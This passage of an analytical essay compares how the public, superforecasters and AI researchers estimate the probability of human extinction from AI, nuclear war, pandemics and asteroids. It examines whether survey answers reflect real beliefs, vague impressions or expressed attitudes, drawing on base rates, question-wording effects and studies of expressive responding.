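The two groups nearly agree on how likely a nuclear weapon is to kill more than 1,000 people. After that, the ratio of the graduates' answers to the superforecasters' rises in almost every row until the last. Apart from the last one, the graduates' answers all lie between 1% and 10%, while the superforecasters' answers to the same questions fall from 4% to 0.001%, a factor of 4,000. The difference between 27 and 5 therefore comes entirely from the superforecasters, who thought nuclear extinction much less likely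 than AI extinction. It doesn't show that the public is especially prone to exaggerate nuclear war.

These rows also test the compression formula more fairly, because nobody chose its values to fit them. With g at 0.7 and an anchor of 50%, the formula turned the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI into the graduates' 2%. It turns 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 into 9.8%, almost exactly what the graduates said. But it turns 0.074% into only 0.6%, and 0.001% into 0.03%, far below the graduates' 2% and 1%. Something else seems to keep their answers at 1% or above, probably the habit of using 1% as the smallest number that feels like a real chance.

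The last row shows that they don't always do this. For 2030, the public's median was 1,000 times lower for AI than for nuclear war. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons the greater danger in the short run, though only by a factor of ten. In 2022, thousands of nuclear warheads existed and no AI could plausibly have killed everyone, and the graduates' answers fit that difference. (Only 478 of them answered the question about nuclear extinction, about half the sample, so the two medians may come partly from different people.)

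The high figures for nuclear extinction may also reflect a real belief that a nuclear war could kill everyone. The graduates' median for extinction by 2100 is one-fifth of their median for catastrophe, compared with about 1/15 for the tournament's nuclear experts and 1/54 for its superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the public and the forecasters disagree more about whether anyone would survive a terrible nuclear war than about whether one will happen. Many people have heard all their lives that nuclear war would be the end of the world. If they believe it, their 2% estimate partly reflects a view about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

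Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would. Those with low estimates pointed out that most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on isolated islands or in the Arctic, which nobody has much reason to bomb.

### What past wars and pandemics can tell us

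A base rate is how often something has happened. Forecasters usually start from one and adjust it for whatever has changed.

Forecasters disagreed about which past events to count when estimating the risk of nuclear war. Most took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings are counted separately. One team noted that the choice could change an estimate tenfold or more.

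An event with a base rate of zero can still have a probability above zero. Some forecasters used the rule of three, which says that if something hasn't happened in n years, you can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is 3.9% a year, which compounds to about 95% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. So the record is compatible with almost any probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and it is even weaker evidence about extinction.

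Some teams tried to learn more from the historical record by counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimating the chance that each would have led to war. But they had to judge which incidents qualified and how close each one came to war, and some near misses may still be secret.

The historical record is much better for pandemics. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risks with the institute, reports that teams most often put the yearly chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%, or 20% to 24% by 2100. Most forecasters went lower because of vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene, although they also mentioned factors that could raise the risk, such as air travel and ageing populations.

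This base rate is still little help in estimating the probability of extinction. A disease that killed 1% of humanity today would kill about 80 million people, and extinction under the tournament's definition would take about a hundred times as many deaths, including people on remote islands. No disease in recorded history has come near that, so a forecaster has to guess how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

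Superforecasters thought that pathogens were much less likely to cause extinction than a catastrophe. According to Hadshar, they gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.0018% chance of causing extinction, which makes a catastrophe about 560 times as likely. For engineered pathogens, they gave 0.8% and 0.01%. They apparently thought that an engineered pathogen was less likely than a natural one to kill a tenth of humanity but more than five times as likely to kill everyone.

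Superforecasters put the combined risk of extinction from pathogens at 0.012%, while biological risk experts put it at 1.01%, which is 84 times as high. For AI and nuclear war, the experts' figures were only 7 or 8 times as high as the superforecasters'. Only seven biological risk experts answered, and the institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on extinction risk, so their median could easily have been very different. Participants gave the pathogen forecasts in a separate survey, without discussing them, because the funders worried that discussion might produce dangerous ideas.

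The institute's articles don't report a public median for pathogens. Subtracting other medians from the total wouldn't give a reliable figure, because medians for separate causes don't generally add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to less than 0.5%, but they gave 1% for the total. If the graduates' medians did add up, AI and nuclear war would account for 4 points of the 5% they gave for extinction from any cause, leaving 1 point for disease, asteroids, climate change and everything else.

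### Asteroids, where there is something to measure

Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting and dating craters, and by counting asteroids through telescopes. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, the researcher Carl Shulman says you would expect an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs about once in a million centuries. That is a chance of about 0.0001% per century, the same number the superforecasters gave for AI extinction by 2030.

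The chance is probably much lower for the present century. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, but below 1 in 150 million in the next hundred years. Astronomers have found almost all the asteroids of that size near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it. The chance of extinction is lower still because some people might survive a hit, although smaller asteroids and comets add a little to the risk.

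The public takes asteroids fairly seriously. In a British survey in 2024, an estimated 25% of adults named asteroids or other cosmic events among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, while only 9% named AI. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, Americans also rated asteroids as more likely than AI to end the human race.

Neither result proves that people overestimate the danger from asteroids. A Briton who thinks the chance is one in a million can list asteroids third if she can't think of anything more likely. The American question had no end date, and a huge impact is close to certain over a long enough period. At one in a million per century, the chance passes 50% after about 69 million years. An American who called it "somewhat likely" may have been right if humanity survives other dangers for that long.

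A percentage for this century would be more informative, because it could be clearly wrong. If someone treats 1% as the smallest real chance and gives that figure for an asteroid, her estimate is 10,000 times too high even by Shulman's figure. If she also says 2% for AI, we learn very little about AI from her answer.

The same check would work for natural causes in general, because humans have survived all of them for about 200,000 years. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record to argue that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or less than 0.6% by 2100. The superforecasters' median for non-human causes was 0.0043%, well below that limit, though *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* points out that this figure leaves out natural diseases. A member of the public who said 1% would be above the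 limit. No such limit exists for AI, because humans have lived alongside capable AI for only a few years.

### Which danger people put first

Rankings avoid the problem of small numbers, because nobody has to choose between 0.1% and 1%. They also show how the public sees AI relative to other threats, and the public doesn't regard it as an unusually great threat in any of the rankings here.

Without giving them a list, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 respondents in Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked them by hand. YouGov had asked Britons a similar question in 2023 but let them choose up to three causes from a list.

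| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 | Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | no figure |
| Nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 0.074% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% | 0.012% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% | 0.0043% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 0.38% |

The first two columns of numbers are shares of people and the last is a probability, so only the order of the risks can be compared across columns. The asteroid figure in the last column also covers other natural disasters, and the 42% for nuclear war includes other weapons of mass destruction.

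Leaving out AI and climate change, the British public and the superforecasters both rank nuclear war first, then pandemics, then asteroids. The superforecasters put AI above all of these, while the public puts it last in this table. People giving careless answers to a strange question would be unlikely to match the superforecasters' order for the other three. The public seems to have some idea of how these dangers compare, as the women in the breast cancer study did about their own risks.

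But news and politics also influence what comes to mind. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters were more likely to name climate change than Conservative and Reform voters were, and men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons. These differences presumably reflect what each group hears and cares about more than any special knowledge of extinction.

People chose AI almost twice as often when it was on a list. They chose nuclear war more often too, perhaps because many people without a list wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. They chose the other three causes less often, partly because people who used YouGov's list chose about two causes on average, while almost everyone who answered the open question gave three. This difference should have lowered AI's share as well, but it rose. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it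 plausible once someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry that it sounds silly. If so, any poll that names AI in the question will record more concern about it than people had before the pollster asked.

Americans ranked AI even further behind the other threats. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, an estimated 42% of adults chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, 8% chose a pandemic and 4% chose AI, the lowest share among the five specific threats listed. Yet in the same organisation's June poll, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 15%.

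These results are hard to reconcile. If the typical respondent really believes that AI has a 15% chance of ending humanity and that nuclear war is more likely to do so, she must put nuclear war above 15% and the two together above 30%. Americans typically give only 5% for all causes combined. The ranking is more believable than the 15%, because it agrees with the British results and people can rank risks without a feel for probabilities. A fear specific to AI is therefore a poor explanation for the high number, since most people who gave it would probably have given a higher one for nuclear war.

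The graduates in the XPT gave AI and nuclear war the same median, 2%, while in a ranking ten times as many people choose nuclear war. These results can be consistent if people see only a small difference between the two risks. If everyone thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI, 100% would choose it in a ranking, even though they could give both the same round percentage.

All of these rankings are from 2023 and 2024. AI has become much more capable since then, and concern that it will end humanity has risen sharply among American liberals, so AI might well rank higher in a new survey.

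### Surveys about extinction in general

Long before chatbots became popular, many people expected humanity to die out. Bruce Tonn reported in 2009 that 45% of almost 600 people who took a web survey believed humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 1,000 years.

In 2013, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Of these, 24% saw at least a 50% chance that humans would be wiped out in the next 100 years. More people, 54%, saw at least that chance of "our way of life" ending in the same period, so people distinguished between collapse and extinction.

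Their scale probably raised the answers. As *Public opinion about existential risk* points out, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", and "Slight possibility" was the label for 2 in 10. Someone who thought extinction was slightly possible and chose by the labels would have given it a 20% chance. In the 2018 survey, where Americans typed their own percentage, only 13% of them gave an answer of 50% or more. Whether the question said "go extinct" or "be wiped out" made no difference in that survey.

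Few people in the 2018 survey answered in fractions of a percent. For the next 100 years, 20% of them typed 0, 12% typed 1 and only 4% typed something in between. Giving people an empty box apparently does little to encourage those who believe the chance is 0.1% to write that down.

Medians can also be very unstable when some people choose tiny numbers and others choose large ones. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people about extinction within 50 years, using the same wording. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold gap that is too large to reflect a real difference in worry. If about half of a sample gives a tiny number, the median can change enormously when just a few people give large numbers instead of tiny ones. The mean is much steadier in such cases, and it stayed between 11% and 18% across Greenberg's studies.

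XPT participants also predicted the year in which humans would die out, a question that involves no percentages. The median was 2500 for the graduates, 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. The graduates were still the most pessimistic group when they didn't have to estimate small probabilities. This is the best evidence that their high estimates aren't only a product of the percentage scale.

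This isn't strong evidence, though. A reader of Williams's account suggested that people had imagined one or two ways for humanity to end and written down the year they pictured, without considering other possibilities. The graduates also expected only 9 billion more births. At the current rate of about 130 million a year, the world will reach that number around 2092, four centuries before the year they gave, so they were probably guessing at both numbers.

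Nor were they pessimistic about everything. They expected 60% of people to live under autocratic governments in 2100, while the superforecasters expected 65.5%.

### People who give high numbers for everything

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters and experts in the XPT who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. The survey of US voters on large-scale AI risks found a similar link among the public. The British survey can't show whether people who fear one cause of extinction also fear the others, because respondents could name only three causes, and each one they named left less room for the rest.

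In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger attributes this pattern to people's general views of how fragile or resilient the world is. Someone who thinks governments usually handle new dangers well will expect them to cope with both AI and engineered diseases, while someone who thinks civilisation is always one mistake away from disaster will give high probabilities for both. Either view could be reasonable.

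The dangers may also be connected. If AI helps people design diseases, or if a major war speeds up the development of dangerous AI, anyone who raises her estimate for one danger should raise her estimate for the other.

But a habit of giving large numbers would produce the same pattern. In the institute's follow-up on the tournament's short-range questions, members of the public who had forecast more accurately tended to give lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. Superforecasters and experts showed no such link. The link among the public suggests some of their high answers come from people who are generally poor at giving probabilities, though accurate forecasters could still be wrong about extinction.

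Asking the same people about rare events with known frequencies would test for compression. It could also show whether they give high estimates out of habit or because they think the world is fragile. Someone who thinks the world is fragile has no reason to give death by lightning a higher chance than anyone else does. If the people who say 15% for AI also say 5% for lightning, they probably use large numbers for everything. If they give sensible answers about lightning and high ones for AI, nuclear war and pandemics, they probably do believe the world is in danger.

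## Whether the answers report beliefs or attitudes

Suppose a pollster asks a woman for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and she says 15%. She may have believed that for months, or she may have had no number in mind and said 15% to show that AI worries her. In the second case, her answer is a poor guide to what she expects, even if she is good with numbers.

Her answer could have come about in four ways:

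- She already believed that the chance was about 15%, and reported it.
- She had a vague belief, such as "unlikely but possible", and the question forced her to turn it into one number.
- She had no view, and made one up from whatever came to mind.
- She used the number to express worry, distrust of AI companies or loyalty to a group. Survey researchers call this expressive responding.

Different people may answer in different ways, and one person may mix them. Her 15% is an estimate of a probability only if she answered in one of the first two ways.

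### Answers made up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people who answer questions about politics have no opinion to report. His data came from Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side twice. If they had all flipped coins, about 10 in 20 would have done so.

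Suppose a share k of people hold a firm opinion and everyone else picks one of the two sides at random each time. The share who take the same side twice is then k + (1 − k)/2. This equals 65% when k is 30%, which leaves 70% with no real opinion.

Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did, which is what you would expect if the changes between interviews were random. If people had been changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third better. He concluded that people with "non-attitudes" were picking an answer to please the interviewer.

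*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which used interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960, rejected this conclusion because people can have a real attitude and still give varying answers. Other critics blamed vaguely worded questions. If they are right, someone who has consistently thought AI extinction unlikely might say 2% one month and 10% the next, because "unlikely" doesn't correspond to any particular number.

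In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed a third explanation. They argued that most people have reasons to favour either side of most issues. When asked for an opinion, people average the reasons that come to mind, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to come up. A person who rarely thinks about an issue may base their answer on a single reason.

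One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers seem to have been sincere, but the teacher had thought of different things each time.

The order of questions can have the same effect. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia.

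This could happen with AI. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes one person who couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably, and another who had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity. Someone might put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% just after Siri gets her message wrong, and at 15% after hearing a scientist's warning on the radio.

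Most people probably don't have a figure ready. When Rethink Priorities asked Britons to name likely causes of extinction without giving them a list, only 9% named AI. The others may still have had a view, but anyone who already believed that AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone would presumably have thought of it.

People who disagreed with the statement often gave a specific reason. Of these, 36% said other priorities came first, 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Those who agreed often just repeated that AI was a risk. This could mean that their agreement was more a feeling than a considered view, but people seldom write much in a comment box, even about things they know well.

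### Answers that express something else

*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) argues that a survey is a conversation, in which people use their answers to do more than report beliefs. It gives the example of someone so eager to vote that he has a car accident on the way to the polls and never gets there. If he later tells a pollster that he voted, his answer is false, but it may convey how much he cares about voting better than a true answer would. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at 50% may mean that the government should do something about it.

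Most experiments on expressive responding concern party politics, where researchers can check the facts. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which they tend to disagree. In the first experiment, which Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes, some participants entered a raffle for a gift card, and each correct answer raised their chance of winning. This cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half.

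In the second experiment, some people could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know. Their gap was about 80% smaller than that among unpaid people, according to an extract in Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013). Bullock and his co-authors concluded that some people had answered to show support for their party, and that others had given its preferred answer while aware that they didn't know the right one.

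Supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy more favorably than supporters of the other party do. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found in *You Cannot be Serious* that paying people to be accurate reduced this difference, and so did on-screen messages that appealed for accuracy without offering money.

The clearest case of expressive responding comes from a 2018 study by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks. They showed Americans two unlabelled photographs of crowds, one from Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and one from Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked some of them which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Clinton voters, and the extra 13% almost certainly did not believe their answer.

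Even there, most Trump voters gave the right answer. Other researchers have found that people usually mean what they say. Adam Berinsky studied political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, and reported in 2018 that very few people endorsed them just to express an attitude. Those who endorsed them mostly seemed to believe them.

The political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for correct predictions about the economy after an election that Trump won, so they couldn't look up the answers. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that he found no evidence of expressive responding. But in an experiment on expected inflation, payment reduced the gap between the parties by about 70%. So it isn't clear how common expressive responding is in forecasts, the closest thing in this research to an estimate of extinction.

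Payment is also an imperfect test. It may make people think harder or guess which answer the researchers will mark as correct, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the unpaid answers were insincere. If payment changes nothing, the reward may have been too small to outweigh the pleasure of cheering.

AI extinction isn't a contest between parties in the way that crowd sizes were in 2017, so party loyalty is less likely to shape people's answers. But people may have more reason to protest, since a high estimate of extinction is one way to tell a pollster that they distrust AI developers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in five countries in which 42% of people believed that these developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed that they do.

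The XPT graduates, at least, don't seem to have been expressing general gloom. Williams reports that they expected 80% of Americans to call themselves happy in 2100, only a little below the 86% who did so in 2019.

### Five ways to tell the accounts apart

The four accounts make different predictions about how people's answers should behave.

| Test | Held belief | Vague belief | Made up on the spot | Expression |
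|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question a few weeks later | Nearly the same number | A different number, but a similar one | Often a very different number | Similar, as long as the feeling lasts |
| Coherence with other answers | Good | The order is right, the sizes are rough | Poor | All answers point the same way, even if they conflict |
| New information | Only relevant evidence matters | Relevant evidence matters, and so does the response scale | Almost anything can matter | Little change unless the feeling changes |
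| Payment for accuracy | No change | Little change | Little change, but many people take money for "don't know" | The answer moves toward what the person believes |
| Behaviour | People act on it if they think acting will help | A weak link | No link | Cheap gestures, few costly ones |

No published survey seems to have run the first test on AI extinction, which would require asking members of the public for a probability and asking them again weeks later, with nothing in between to change their minds. Polls in which the overall share stays the same can't replace this test, because individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the American data that Zaller and Feldman present, about 41% of people favoured cooperation with Russia in January 1980 and 43% did in June, yet only half of the respondents gave the same answer both times. Individual opinions could have been just as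 unstable between the two YouGov polls in April 2023 that both found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race.

There is more evidence on how estimates respond to new information. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median estimate rose from around 50% to 70% in one evening, while the estimates of the specialists whom Karger and colleagues studied barely changed in four months. Many in the audience probably weren't committed to their first estimate, though hearing new arguments is a sensible reason to change it.

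The XPT graduates' estimates of AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million with a new response format and a list of rare events, neither of which is a good reason to change an estimate. This suggests that most of them had only a vague belief or were making up an answer, rather than reporting a definite probability they had in mind.

Payment is the hardest test to apply, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. One solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans were still around in 2030.

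Researchers can use such bets to detect a belief that the risk is very high, but not a belief that it is small. Leaving interest aside, a person who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 2% should be willing to repay up to $102 for every $100 she receives now (100 / 0.98). Ten years of interest at 4% would add $48. The repayment she accepts could therefore depend more on her need for cash than on her view of AI.

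The on-screen appeals that Prior and colleagues used would be easier, since they work without a prize or a known answer. A pollster could ask half of a sample to answer as accurately as possible, and offer everyone a "don't know" option. If estimates of AI extinction were much lower in that half than in the other, people probably gave some of the high numbers to express an attitude rather than a belief. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

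### A year that implies a probability

The XPT allows a rough test of coherence, because the graduates also gave the year in which they expected humans to die out. Their median was 2500. Suppose this means an even chance of extinction by then, and that the yearly chance r stays constant. From 2022 to 2500 is 478 years, so:

(1 − r)^478 = 0.5, which gives r = 0.145% a year

The chance of extinction in the 78 years to 2100 is then 1 − (1 − r)^78, or about 11%. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups, alongside each group's stated chance of extinction from any cause.

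| Group | Median year of extinction | Implied chance by 2100 | Stated chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2500 | 11% | 5% |
| Experts | 6261 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 15,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

The year the graduates gave implies a probability of extinction about twice the one they stated as a percentage, and 1.6 million times the 1 in 15 million they gave in the follow-up. If the yearly risk were constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean humanity had an even chance of surviving for another 810 million years.

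The yearly risk doesn't have to be constant. The graduates' 5% and their year 2500 are consistent if the yearly risk is about 2.4 times as high after 2100 as before, and someone who expects technology to become more dangerous could easily believe that. For 2500 to be consistent with 1 in 15 million, the yearly risk would have to jump about two million-fold in 2100. The percentage is therefore much closer than the 1 in 15 million to what the graduates seemed to expect when they answered in years.

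Experts and superforecasters gave a higher chance of extinction by 2100 than the years they gave imply. They may expect the danger to be greatest soon and to fall if humanity survives it. This idea is called the time of perils, and forecasters in the tournament disagreed about it. Both groups also gave a range of years, which fits their probabilities well. In their range, the experts gave a 5% chance of extinction by 2080, close to the 6% they gave for 2100. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2250, which is compatible with the 1% they gave for 2100.

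These are group medians, so the graduate who gave the middle year may not be the one who gave the middle probability, and not every graduate answered every question. But if the same people had answered both questions consistently and assumed a constant risk, the medians would have agreed, because anyone who gave an earlier year would also have given a higher probability. Since the medians don't agree, some graduates must have expected the risk to change, contradicted themselves, or pictured one disaster and written down its date.

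Americans gave more consistent answers in the 2018 survey on Mechanical Turk. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports median estimates of 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. A constant risk of 5% per century would add up to 23% over 500 years, which is close to the 20% people gave. Their median of 1% for 50 years implies about four times as much risk in the second half of the coming century as in the first, which is a reasonable belief. You wouldn't expect such orderly medians if most people had picked numbers at random.

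*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a survey of 300 Americans about existential risk from AI, reports that some people contradicted themselves and that not everyone took all the questions seriously.

The coherence results best fit the explanation that people hold a vague belief. People see more danger over longer periods, but they don't seem to know whether "unlikely" means one in twenty or one in millions.

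### What people do about it

If people really believed that AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone, you might expect them to do something about it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages about AI most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four random messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and the least compelling.

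Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test ranked messages against each other, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all six moved people to act. Participants didn't have to sign anything, so the test didn't measure whether they would act. The three messages about extinction are also a small sample of what someone could write on the subject, and a single message can change a theme's result, as when an unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

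Ranking extinction below other concerns doesn't show disbelief either. A mother who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and the chance that a chatbot will harm her son at 10% may care more about the chatbot, which would be consistent with her beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about something so far from their own experience.

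People may also feel that nothing they do will matter. In the surveys and focus groups behind the paper, participants described AI as something that happens to them. Many cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This doesn't mean they doubted that AI could take their jobs.

But a sense of powerlessness can't be the whole explanation, because messages about jobs did best in the same test. People would have to feel more powerless about extinction than about jobs. That is plausible, since a worker can retrain and nobody can prepare for the end of humanity, but the test didn't measure it.

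Searching the internet takes no political power, yet Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people search for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The lack of searches for extinction is some evidence that few people think about it much, which fits with the finding that most Americans worried little about AI in daily life. However, some people may avoid looking the subject up because it frightens them.

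Larger decisions are no easier to interpret. Williams mentions a 2021 survey in which about 2% of American adults under 50 said they didn't plan to have children because of concerns about the future. In the 2018 survey on extinction, 13% of people saw at least a 50% chance of it within 100 years, so most of that group were presumably not avoiding parenthood for that reason. But a couple who expect extinction in 80 years may still want children, who could live long and happy lives before then.

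A better test would ask people how likely AI extinction is and whether they think anything can be done to lower that probability, so that researchers don't mistake powerlessness for disbelief. The researchers could then pay everyone a few dollars and offer to pass some of it to a group that works on the problem. If the estimates reflect beliefs, then among people who think such work helps, those who estimated 15% should donate more than those who estimated 0.1%. If they donate the same amount, the estimates probably reflect something else.

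### If the numbers are attitudes

A government that weighs the cost of a safety rule against the lives it might save needs a probability. If the public's 15% expresses distrust of AI companies, or if people made it up on the spot, multiplying it by eight billion people gives a meaningless number of expected deaths. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger suggested checking whether a decision changes when you replace one group's forecast with another's. If a rule is worth having at 0.38%, it is also worth having at 15%, so the government can adopt it without settling what the public meant.

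For many decisions, asking people what they want done would be simpler than asking for a probability. Karger suspected that groups whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might favour the same common-sense policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed objected mainly to comparing AI with nuclear war, and Rethink Priorities pointed out that they might still support action on AI.

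Expressive answers can matter even when they are useless as forecasts. Caplan's blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter* makes this point about the experiments by Bullock and colleagues. Nobody pays voters to be accurate, so the answers people give without payment may be the better guide to how they will vote. If half of constituents' reported fear of AI disappeared when a researcher offered them a gift card, a politician would still have to deal with all of it in an election.

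Attitudes that people form on the spot are less dependable. A voter who supports strict rules because a pollster has just mentioned extinction may oppose them a month later when an advertisement mentions jobs or competition with China, much as the teacher forgot about schools. Zaller later acknowledged that his theory had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of people who care strongly about one issue.

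Converse called the people who hold stable opinions on an issue an "issue public", and the smallest he found included less than 20% of the electorate. AI extinction may have an issue public too, made up of people who have followed the arguments and would give much the same number next year. They would be too few to determine the median in a national poll, but they are the people most likely to write to their representatives about it. A pollster would have to ask the same people more than once to find them.

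## Whether researchers' and forecasters' estimates are distorted in the same way

If members of the public turn a vague "unlikely" into whatever number the question suggests, AI researchers and superforecasters may do the same. They have more practice with numbers and know more about AI, but nobody has experience of human extinction to draw on. Any distortion in the superforecasters' answers would also change the gap between their 0.38% and the public's 2% or 15%.

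### Three wordings put to AI researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. The survey ran in autumn 2023. Most respondents gave a probability for one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

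| Version | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

We can compare these numbers with each other, but not directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because disempowerment is a broader outcome than extinction and the first two versions have no end date.

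The second of the two undated versions should get lower answers, because it covers only a loss of control of AI, while the first also covers other ways AI could destroy humanity, such as people using it to build weapons. But the researchers' median answer to the second version was twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The smaller 2022 survey also produced medians of 5% and 10%. Different people saw each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group made the same kind of mistake that YouGov noticed in the public's answers about concern. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

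Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of very capable AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome a mean of 9%, compared with 14% to 19% when asked only about extinction or disempowerment. The lower figure is odd, because for that question they were told to assume that such AI would exist, which should raise the risk. Partition dependence would explain it, since an even split over five outcomes puts 20% on the worst, while an even split between yes and no puts 50% on it. Some researchers may also think that humanity could lose power to AI without this being extremely bad. The medians were much closer, at 5% for the worst outcome and 5% or 10% for the direct questions, which is why Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent.

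Round numbers seem to be as popular among researchers as among the public. Grace and colleagues don't list how many people gave each answer, but they report the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. It was 19 points for the first version, 29 for the second and 19.9 for the third. Quartiles of 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20% would give exactly these distances. On a separate question about how much AI progress would have been lost with half the funding, computing power or other inputs, so many researchers answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected they had misunderstood it.

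Their forecasts of dates also depended on the wording. Half the researchers were given certain years and estimated the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task by then. The other half were given certain probabilities and estimated the years when they would be reached. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 34 years, and the second group's implied one in 17 years. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116.

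These effects are far smaller than the 600,000-fold fall in the graduates' answers, but nobody asked the researchers to answer as "1 in X". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to them "at some scale", though they expect quantitative training to reduce it. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and infer that examples of rare events wouldn't lower the answers radically. That inference is weak because people who already find the risk high have more reason to think about it, and thinking about AI doesn't teach anyone to distinguish 1% from one in a million.

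The 2,778 researchers were 15% of those contacted, so the people who answered may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

### How far the specialists disagree with each other

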